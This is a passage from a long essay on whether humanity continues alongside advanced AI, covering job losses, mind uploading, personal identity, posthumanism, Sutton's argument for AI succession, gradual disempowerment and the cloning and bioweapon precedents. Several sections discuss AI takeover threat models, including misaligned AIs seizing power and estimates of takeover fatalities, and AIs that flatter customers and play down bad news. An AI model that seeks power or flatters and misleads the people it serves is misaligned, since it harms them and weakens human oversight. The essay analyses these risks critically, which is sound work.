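So far the American figures are less dramatic. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than one million people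 American employers lay off in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction related to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend.

The count of layoffs could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better than admitting that sales are poor. The count also misses companies that simply stop hiring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to measure this in a report that Axios describes in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and the report attributes the gap to people never being hired.

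The report names AI only as a possible cause. Technology companies recruited heavily in 2021 and then stopped, and higher interest rates discouraged expansion, so some of the missing jobs might be missing even without AI. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued, and the unemployment rate leaves out graduates who give up looking for work. The figures are consistent with AI having begun to close off office careers to young people, but also with AI having had little effect so far. They don't show a general collapse in demand for human work, but they can't rule one out for 2030, since most models that can do a day's work unaided are very new.

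### A life in which nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if everyone were rich and machines could do everything better. Losing paid work is the easier part, because people could turn to hobbies, study, exercise and their children. But he thinks sufficiently advanced technology would undermine the reasons for many of these too, because people could still do them but would no longer need to do them to get the results. Nobody would have to go to the gym if a pill had the same effect, or study if a device could put the knowledge straight into the brain. A robot might even look after a child better than its parents could.

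Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, fill their experience with beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club herself, so a machine can't achieve it for her. Some natural purposes might survive too. If your friend wants you in particular to come to her wedding, a robot can't take your place, even if it would be better company.

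Chess offers some support for this. People still play it passionately although a phone can beat the world champion, and they usually choose their own moves. But chess is a hobby for nearly everyone who plays it, and they have the rest of their lives for things that matter outside the game. It's harder to imagine a life made up entirely of goals like winning at chess. A doctor who cures a child is glad mainly that the child is well. If she learned that a machine would have cured the child anyway, and that the hospital had let her try because she seemed bored, her satisfaction would probably vanish. Bostrom could reply that she cares more about sick children getting well than about being the one who helps them, and that no decent person would keep diseases going to give doctors a purpose. He would be right, but she may still have lost something, even if a world without disease is worth the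 loss.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks people lose sight of what they are when they measure themselves by tasks. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects to the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of AI, how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or the capacity to reflect on itself could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She agrees with him that dangerous systems need much better regulation, but she thinks calling them "superhuman" reduces a person to a set of tasks, so that anything that performs them better must be more than a person. OpenAI's charter is open to the same objection because it defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition seems to leave out raising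 a child, which is mostly unpaid but is a large part of many people's lives.

Vallor is right that being better than people at tasks is different from being better than people. A crane can lift more than a weightlifter, but that doesn't make it superhuman. Her argument relies partly on the claim that "an AI tool is dark inside", meaning that it has no experiences, which is less certain than she makes it sound. But she doesn't need this claim, because even if an AI were conscious, a person's worth wouldn't fall each time the AI got better at mathematics, just as a child doesn't become less valuable when a cleverer one joins the class.

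Bengio can defend the word "superhuman" as a description of abilities. He can use it to warn governments that a system could outwit the people trying to control it, and the warning applies whether or not the system has empathy, though a lack of empathy would make matters worse. "Superhuman at chess" or "superhuman at diagnosis" would be clear enough without implying anything about people as a whole. Someone who accepted Vallor's point might stop feeling the shame Anders described, because he would no longer think of his hands as inferior tools. But it wouldn't help him in the labour market, where employers do pay mostly for tasks.

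## If people merge with machines, has humanity continued?

People who fear becoming obsolete could try to merge with the machines that outperform them. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a bundle of brain enhancements called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If customers still exist at the end, humanity could change completely without losing anyone, but the process might instead replace them.

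Turner and Schneider describe two ways a person might not survive Merge. The new machinery might have no experiences, or it might be conscious but be somebody else.

### One neuron at a time

The best-known argument that the machinery would be conscious is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) ("qualia" are felt experiences). He defends a form of functionalism on which two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, described in enough detail to determine everything the system would say or do.

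Chalmers assumes that he is wrong and tries to show that this leads somewhere incredible:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same functional organisation, had no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into that copy gradually. They would replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons remained.
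3. Because each chip does its neuron's job, the person would talk and behave in the same way throughout.
4. Consciousness would have to disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
5. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
6. If it faded, someone halfway through would have faint experiences but sincerely describe them as vivid.
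7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy would probably be conscious.

Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through having his neurons replaced with silicon chips, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about a noise he barely hears. He isn't ill or confused, yet he is wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers admits that this could happen but uses the example to argue that it is unlikely.

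If function is enough for consciousness, a person could become a machine and remain conscious. But the argument covers only chips that do exactly what neurons do, and nobody would buy Merge just to duplicate their neurons. A chip that improved on a neuron would change the brain's functional organisation, so the argument doesn't establish what an enhanced customer's experiences would be like, or whether she would have any.

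### Objections from biology

The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, Joe's experience would change, but he might not notice, because people's experience can change without their experiencing it as a change.

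Other critics doubt that surgeons could carry out the second step. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. Seth adds that some of the electrical spikes a neuron fires help protect it from damaging forms of oxygen, so signalling is part of how the neuron stays alive. If no chip could do all this, the patient's behaviour would change and the argument would lose its starting premise.

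A functionalist can answer that the chips just need to copy more biological detail. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests that such details might limit which algorithms could produce a mind, without ruling out digital minds. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) asks critics to specify which structure is missing, so that engineers could include it. That is a fair demand in a philosophical argument, but if the chips were for sale, the burden would fall on the seller, who would have to know which details mattered before operating on anyone.

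Bekkers and Ciaunica, who hold that only living things can be conscious, expect the patient's experience to fade while her behaviour stays the same, an outcome Chalmers finds incredible. Her thoughts might come to seem mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" remained. Bekkers and Ciaunica cite, as partial support, people with artificial limbs, one of whom compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But that person could say that the limb felt wrong, whereas Joe can't report such a feeling because his chips make him say whatever his neurons would have made him say.

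In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading of experience. Suppose that seeing the game simply is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. Halfway through, there would be no fact about whether Joe saw vivid red, though he certainly wouldn't be seeing pink. Joe would then never be wrong in the way Chalmers describes. But this view requires accepting that there might be no fact about whether Joe is conscious at all, which is much harder to believe than that there is no fact about whether a man with thin hair is bald.

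Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" of whether silicon can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a part of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip, and researchers would ask the patient whether anything was missing. If patients reported a loss, that would be good evidence against the chip. A report that nothing was missing would be much weaker evidence in its favor. A person who doubts that silicon can be conscious has no reason to believe a half-silicon patient who says that it is, a difficulty the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the "audience problem", according to Downes.ca. A chip that perfectly copied the neurons would also lead the patient to give the same answer whether or not it supported consciousness.

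Turner and Schneider therefore advise people to add AI components to an intact brain rather than replace brain tissue with them. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about survival to customers, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

### Would it still be you?

Suppose the machinery is conscious. Turner and Schneider describe one theory on which a person is essentially her brain and body. On that theory, Merge would end her life at some point during the five years, even if a conscious being emerged from it. The rival psychological theory holds that a person survives through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits, which Merge might preserve.

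Derek Parfit worked out the most influential version of the psychological theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose a clinic uploads a copy of Maria's mind and leaves the original Maria unharmed. Both Marias remember her childhood and intend to finish her novel. They are two people, so they can't both be the Maria who walked in. Yet each has the same psychological links to her that anyone has to the person they were yesterday. Parfit thought these links were what people had reason to care about. He considered a machine that sends a copy of him to Mars and leaves the original on Earth with a few days to live, and he held that dying while the copy lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival.

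If the clinic offered Maria a painless death on Tuesday because her copy was doing well, she would almost certainly refuse. Many people conclude that a scan that destroys the brain would kill her too, since it produces the same upload and differs only in what happens to the original. Parfit argued instead that the upload has everything worth having in survival, so ordinary survival involves less than we suppose. Better scanners couldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about everything a scanner could detect. But even someone who agrees with Parfit has no reason to want Maria dead, since her death would do nothing for the copy and the world would lose whatever she was going to do next.

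Parfit also explained why gradual change might not preserve a person. He imagined surgeons replacing his cells a few at a time with cells like Greta Garbo's, until the person on the table was just like Garbo in body and mind. The first patient is clearly Parfit and the last clearly isn't, but it's hard to believe that any one cell makes the difference. A merger with AI could follow the same course. Suppose each upgrade preserves 99% of a person's remaining links to her original self. After 100 upgrades she has about 37% of them, and after 500 she has less than 1%. Each version remembers the one before, so the chain is unbroken even though almost nothing of the original person is left. Parfit thought the direct links mattered more than the chain. If he was right, a gradual merger could have the same result as replacement, even though no single step replaces anyone.

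### Growing up into something else

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive, even if it changed them enormously. He asks readers to picture their 170th birthday, when they are healthier than ever and listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

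He thinks the case that she would still be the same person is strongest when the change is gradual, adds abilities without removing old ones, and preserves her memories, friendships and many of her basic desires. It also helps if she chooses each step freely and competently and the change makes sense as part of her life story, though he doesn't require all of this. People change a great deal when they emigrate or adopt a religion, and he sees no reason to be stricter about technology. Every adult has already been through a greater change, from a baby to a person with far greater mental powers and almost no memory of babyhood, and nobody thinks it would have been better for them to stay babies.

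The comparison with growing up is good evidence that a large change can be worth having. But babies have no marriages or half-finished novels to lose, and they are looked after by adults who have already grown up. Bostrom accepts that commitments can matter. His example is Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife, while she wants above all that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might be bad for Mr Bloggs, but regards him as a special case.

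The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that the problem is much more general, because the value of experiences is relative to a species and humans therefore have strong reason to remain human. A mother who became a thousand times cleverer might find her children's conversation too simple to hold her interest. She might be happy, but she would have lost something she had every reason to want to keep. Agar doesn't oppose enhancement as such. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, recalls that Agar had earlier defended parents' freedom to enhance their future children, provided the enhancements widened the children's choices.

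Bostrom could answer that clever adults enjoy the company of toddlers, and that his posthumans would have deeper feelings as well as sharper minds. That might be true if somebody designed them that way. Agar's argument gives a person good reason to refuse an upgrade that would stop her caring about the people she loves. It gives her less reason to stay within the human range, because being human now doesn't show that she ought to remain so, and some of what people value, such as mathematics, might mean more to a posthuman.

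Agar also warns that the most dramatic enhancements could kill the people who chose them, and he treats uploading as a bet. Suppose Maria has 40 healthy years left and an upload would run for 1,000. If she counts only years, a destructive upload is the better bet when her chance of surviving it is above 4%. But a society that could upload her would probably also have excellent medicine, and the better her alternatives, the harder uploading is to justify. If doctors could give her 500 years in her own body, her chance of surviving the upload would have to be above 50%.

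### Minds made partly of tools

Agar assumes there is a human way of being that technology could take people away from. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had already given a reason to doubt this in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

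Clark applied the idea to AI in a 2025 paper, "Extending Minds with Generative AI". He argues that people have always built their minds partly out of things outside their heads, and that fears about AI resemble Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory. He cites evidence that human Go players began making more original moves after programs surpassed them. If he is right, merging with machines would continue something humans have done at least since they began to write.

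A notebook holds only what Otto put there, whereas an AI reaches its own conclusions and its maker can alter it overnight. It would be unwise to trust an AI as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, and Clark himself says people will have to learn when to rely on these systems. Turner and Schneider raise a related worry about lifelogging, in which people wear cameras all day and software can arrange the pictures into a story. The pictures could strengthen someone's links to her past. But some philosophers think that being a person involves making sense of one's own life, and a person who left that to the software would have a life story she hadn't written herself.

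The extended mind thesis also gives less support to uploading than to wearing a device. Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, nobody would say Otto had survived just because the notebook outlasted him.

### When everybody changes

A species can end without its members dying. If all eight billion people became posthuman and survived the change, there would be no *Homo sapiens* left.

Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" hides this route to extinction. In Torres's view, people who hear it think of those who want to build machines that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island", so those who want to become digital beings themselves can pass for defenders of humanity. Torres's examples include Amodei, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres calls lasting coexistence between posthumans and ordinary humans "totally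 implausible", and adds that the posthumans might even think it kinder to let ordinary humans die out. According to Torres, Yudkowsky has asked whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

Torres is right that the term leaves out one way the species could end. But a passing remark about sadness isn't a plan to remove anyone, and the claim that posthumans would displace everyone else is a forecast about competition. People who hope to merge with machines can also reply that a change each person chooses is not a killing. Torres's own account of extinction supports this reply, since it counts only the suffering and early deaths that extinction involves.

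That defence works only for people who survive the procedure. If the brain theory is true, uploading kills the customer, and a customer who expected to wake up in the computer never agreed to die. Her consent also doesn't cover anyone else. Turner and Schneider worry that schools, employers or governments might one day require implants, and a worker who must accept one or lose her job has hardly chosen it freely.

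Even a completely voluntary merger settles the future of only the people who take part. Unless they live forever, somebody must come after them. If they have children who grow up and make their own choice about merging, humanity continues much as it always has. But minds they design from scratch won't be continuous with anyone, even if the designers were once human. People would then have to ask whether those minds continue humanity, as they now ask about AI.

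### Could an AI be one of "us"?

Some definitions of humanity are already broad enough to include such minds. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli notes that Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruin its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Sauchelli asks whether an AI could be one of the beings whose survival is at stake, and argues that the answer depends on what we are.

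Animalists think each of us is a living organism. People who hold the psychological view think each of us is a mind, but they disagree about whether a mind needs a biological brain. The table shows whether "we" would still exist in four futures under each view.

| What happens | We are organisms | We are minds that need a biological brain | We are minds that a suitable machine could run |
|---|---|---|---|
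| Our descendants evolve into a new species with similar minds | Yes, if related species count | Yes | Yes |
| Machinery replaces everything except our brains | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone uploads | No | No | Yes, if enough of each mind carries over |
| Only conscious digital AIs remain | No | No | Possibly |

Sauchelli thinks many people who study existential risk would deny that the second future was extinction, which suggests that they hold some version of the psychological view. If so, he says, they shouldn't describe AI as a threat to us as members of *Homo sapiens*. The psychological view would also add risks, such as an event that erased everyone's memories, which might count as the end of us even if every body survived.

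If some AIs could be "us", a future with only those AIs left would not necessarily be our extinction. Sauchelli imagines AIs that try to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental catastrophe and fail. Someone who counted the AIs as members of humanity could reasonably think their survival better than a world with nobody left. But by the same definition, humanity would also have survived if the AIs had caused the catastrophe. An organisation that existed only to prevent existential risks might then treat a lethal takeover by conscious machines as less serious than a pandemic that left no survivors of any kind.

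Writers on existential risk want a definition of "us" that includes our descendants and excludes dangerous AI. Such a definition seems hard to draw fairly, since we don't expel people from humanity for being dangerous. Sauchelli doubts that current AIs count as "us", because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are. He adds that current AIs might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

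## Will competition push humans aside whatever anyone chooses?

Whether an AI could count as one of "us" becomes an urgent matter if AIs are going to take over anyway. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, thinks some kind of succession is inevitable. He gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
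2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". The second possibility makes his claim weaker than it sounds, because the claim would come true even if no machine ever ruled anything, as long as enhanced people displaced ordinary ones. AI seems the more probable successor because enhancing people is slow, but none of the four steps in his argument establishes that.

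The first step is true, but people have often acted together without a world government. Countries that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Stopping a technology requires agreement only among those who can build it, and few companies and governments can build the most advanced AI.

Sutton's forecast may not need the second step, because companies already build models that nobody fully understands. They train them by adjusting huge numbers of settings until the models perform well. His optimism needs the step more, because he celebrates a move from "replicators", such as parents who produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, to minds that people design and understand. Today's models are still a lot like those children, since people produce them without fully understanding how they work.

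Human ability is clearly not a natural limit, since chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago. But researchers can decide whether to stop there, so the third step depends on the first. If the few governments that matter agreed on a limit and enforced it, development could stop at that limit.

The fourth step is the hardest to judge. Humans control the planet largely because they are cleverer than other animals, so something cleverer might control it instead. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, rates a version of this argument "somewhat suggestive" but doesn't think it is valid. The cleverest people rarely rule. For example, the physicists who built the first atomic bombs didn't decide where to drop them. Still, the difference in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the one Sutton has in mind between AIs and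 humans, and companies are already giving AIs goals, money and access to other computers. If there are many AIs, only some need to seek power for the step to hold.

Sutton says all four steps seem "clear and sure to happen". If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, his conclusion would be about 66% likely, which is high enough to take seriously but far from inevitable.

Patel accepted all four steps but not Sutton's attitude to them. Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis. Sutton said most people have little influence over events now, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is pretty bad. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change.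 Sutton did agree that change should be voluntary, but this fits badly with his forecast, because people's consent can't make a difference if succession will happen whatever they choose.

### Losing a race that nobody meant to start

Competition could displace humans even if no AI sought power. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes possible futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating "all forms of being that we care about". Evolution occurs whenever things copy themselves, vary, and pass on variations that affect how many copies they make. Software can meet these conditions, and it can copy itself in minutes.

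Suppose there are two kinds of digital worker. Strivers spend everything they earn on making more copies of themselves, and their number doubles every year. Hobbyists spend a little on music and friendship, so their number grows by only 90% a year. If strivers start as 1% of the population, they will be half of it after about 90 years and 99% after about 180. If the same growth happened every month, strivers would reach 99% in about 15 years.

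In this example, the number of hobbyists keeps rising as long as there is room for more, and nobody attacks anyone. The hobbyists are in danger once resources run out, because the strivers can then outbid them for the computing power they need to keep running. But if hobbyists own their computers and the law protects them, they can carry on indefinitely as a small minority. Selection by itself shrinks a group's share of the population, but it eliminates the group only if competitors can take the resources its members need to survive.

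Humans would be at a disadvantage in a competition to reproduce, because they take about twenty years to raise an adult and spend much of their income on things other than children. Bostrom (2009) notes that our instincts about having children don't maximise the number of our descendants, and that biological evolution needs many generations to change such instincts. Selection has therefore barely begun to act against small families in rich countries, but competition with software could put those families at a disadvantage much sooner.

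Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits succeed. A tax on copying might do this, as might a rule that every digital worker gets time off. The policy would have to be global because strivers who escaped it would outgrow everyone else. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) calls a world with a single decision-maker at the top a "singleton" and says that one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. But a singleton could also be bad, and it would have no rival to remove it. An agreement limited to controlling this competition would be safer, if it held.

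### When institutions stop needing people

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several colleagues described another way people could lose influence, which they called gradual disempowerment. It would happen step by step, without any takeover, as institutions stopped needing people. Companies now need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to carry them on. This dependence gives people influence over all three, which AI could weaken.

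In the economy, people would lose control over decisions as well as wages. A manager who lets an AI choose suppliers and investments may outcompete one who insists on checking every choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still officially do it.

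If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing and fighting, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. A general strike wouldn't stop the economy, and a ruler wouldn't have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The argument about culture is that competition has kept cultures more or less compatible with human life, because a society whose beliefs stopped its people from working or raising children would lose out to its neighbours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post otherwise critical of the theory, calls this a great point. If AIs did the work, a society could adopt beliefs that were terrible for people and still grow rich.

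Each loss makes the others worse. Suppose the owners of an AI company want a region's farmland for data centres. They have money for lobbying, the government depends on their taxes, and AI systems write most of the news voters read, which portrays small farms as sentimental waste. The farmers lose the dispute, and the government then depends on them even less, so the owners win the next one more easily.

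The farmers may keep their votes throughout and even become richer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic means of regaining that influence. A vote is such a means if officials and machines still carry out what the voters decide.

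*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that somebody will own the AIs. If AIs can't own property, everything they earn goes to human owners. If they can, competition between AIs that are cheap to copy might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything they earned beyond that. People with money would also decide which films, news and friendly chatbots were worth making. The post therefore predicts that a few people will end up with extreme power, and argues that it is hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose theirs. AIs that did what these people asked could warn them of the danger and help them reach an agreement. Its guess is that everyone losing power to AIs that work as intended is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs that don't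 work as intended.

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but people who own nothing might be hardly better off powerless under a few hundred owners than under machines. Ownership also depends on courts and police, and an owner who can't follow what her companies are doing may not notice when they stop acting in her interest.

The post also tries to make the best case that everyone could lose. In its scenario, about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs sell AIs that don't seek power but have slightly wrong goals. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down bad news, and adopt beliefs that justify the choice. A minority insists on truthful AI and invests carefully, but it keeps shrinking because its members start fewer AI companies. The scenario is coherent, but it requires millions of clever AIs to work for years on how to give AIs the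 right goals without solving the problem.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that theories of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. In the 1830s, English farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Kulveit and colleagues, however, assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

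Jedlička is right that people will resist. But the screenwriters had power because the studios needed their scripts. If the theory is correct, the same strike would achieve much less once a studio could manage without writers, so resistance is most likely to succeed while people are still needed.

### Would anyone spare the Earth?

Even if machines gained most of the power, people might keep a small place for themselves. Some effective accelerationists argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. The figures seem to be on their side. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius equal to our distance from the Sun, and the Earth catches only a disc of it:

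share of sunlight = π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*²

*R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could therefore leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, since he could spend it on something he wanted. An AI that cared nothing for people would likewise have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of energy for them.

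Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could trade with a superintelligence to keep the Earth's sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't make trading with people more profitable than taking what they have. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but often took it instead. People would have to use the sunlight to make something that a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight, which seems very unlikely.

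Several readers objected to the example of Arnault because he has given large sums to charity. One added that people would only be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. These criticisms of the example are fair, but they support Yudkowsky's main point because they rely on Arnault's goodwill, not the size of his fortune.

Earth receives such a small share of the Sun's output that an AI using all of that output might need very little goodwill to leave Earth its sunlight. If the AI devoted a millionth of its energy to what humans wanted, that would be about 2,200 times the sunlight Earth receives. A trillionth would be only about 1/450 of that sunlight. Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might well care about us slightly, as people care slightly about many creatures that have no power over them. People spend far more than a millionth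 of their resources on weaker creatures, though they also farm and kill them in enormous numbers.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how likely AIs with the wrong goals would be to spare humans after seizing power. By its estimate, the delay to industry and the lost sunlight from keeping humans alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The paper gives a rough estimate of 85% for the chance that such AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. It puts the chance that such a motive exists and is strong enough at about 70%.

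It still expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%, partly because the takeover itself could kill many people. One reader who followed the same reasoning gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. Nobody has data on what such AIs would want, so these numbers mostly show how much two thoughtful people can disagree. Survival might also be grim, since an AI that wanted only to keep humans alive could boil the oceans and house people in a shelter.

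Competition could also make sparing the Earth a much greater sacrifice for an AI. The Sun has about five billion years left, so an AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a month. But suppose several AIs are racing, and each doubles its industry every month. An AI that waits a month to protect the Earth ends up half the size of its rivals. Even one that liked people might decide that helping them would put it too far behind. If every AI had to obey the same rule protecting the Earth, none would fall behind, and each would again lose little by sparing it.

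Property rights are one rule of that kind, and they might protect people even from AIs that didn't care about them. AIs would have to make deals with one another, and they might not trust an AI that robbed the weak. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that an AI could show it was reliable, at little loss to itself, by leaving humans alone. But an AI that saw another rob humans might conclude only that it should avoid becoming weak.

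Honest enforcement might not save people from bad bargains either. Another reader asks how we could respect the property rights of dogs, since a dog can't tell a fair deal from a swindle. People dealing with superintelligences might legally sign away everything they owned within a few years. The law already limits what children can sign away, and similar limits could protect adults if whoever enforced the limits wanted them to work. People under such protection might be safe and comfortable, but they would have only half of coexistence, because they would keep resources without much say in what happened.

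### Believing that nobody can stop it

If enough people believe succession is inevitable, their belief could help bring it about. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

AI companies could be in a similar position. Suppose the heads of two companies are each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. Each assigns a value of 10 to both stopping, 6 to being the only one to build it, 4 to both building it, and 0 to stopping while the other builds it. Stopping is then the better choice only if the other is more than 50% likely to stop. If both have heard for years that nobody can prevent superintelligence, each will expect the other to build it and will therefore build it too. Each will then take the other's decision as proof that it was inevitable.

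Changing people's beliefs wouldn't always help. If building the AI alone were worth 12, both would build it whatever they expected the other to do, and only enforcement could stop them. An AI company that expects enormous profits, or a government that expects military supremacy, may be in this position. For someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, the choice still depends on what they expect the other to do.

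The belief might also spread because it is comforting to think that nobody is to blame for failing to stop AI. Kulveit, who also wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects comforting ideas to present replacement as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Inevitability may be the easiest of these to accept, because a person can believe in it without wanting humanity to disappear.

It also suits the technology leaders O'Sullivan criticises, because the only choice it leaves the public is which company should build superintelligence. Their interest is a good reason to check their claims, but an answer to Sutton's four steps shouldn't depend on anyone's motives.

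Predictions can also prevent the outcomes they describe. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, pitting people whose living depends on AI against those it has harmed. A warning that AI will make everyone powerless might lead people to give up or to protest.

### Technologies that people held back

The historian Alex Roland, as Jedlička summarises him, argues that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Almost everybody has decided against human reproductive cloning. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, proved that scientists could clone a mammal from an adult's cell, and within a few years dozens of countries had banned the cloning of human babies. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method, but no one has produced good evidence of a cloned human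 baby.

They managed this without a world government. The United Nations couldn't agree on a binding treaty and settled in 2005 for a declaration, and the United States still has no federal ban. The first step of Sutton's argument was also true of cloning, yet it didn't lead to cloned people.

But cloning was easy to give up. It was dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few people wanted it. No country fell behind its rivals by refusing to clone people. AI, by contrast, already makes a great deal of money, and governments consider it important to their military strength. A single violation could also do more damage with AI. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo when he announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A court sent him to prison, and the taboo remained in place. If one company built a superintelligence that nobody could control,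 there might be no chance to punish the company afterwards.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because rival armies had developed them. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons altogether. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Even so, most countries have not pursued biological weapons, and the world's militaries have not entered a general biological arms race.

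Inspectors would have some advantages with AI that they lack with biological weapons. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, while training the most advanced AI models takes enormous data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. But inspectors would still have to find out what a data centre is running. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a limit would become harder to enforce each year.

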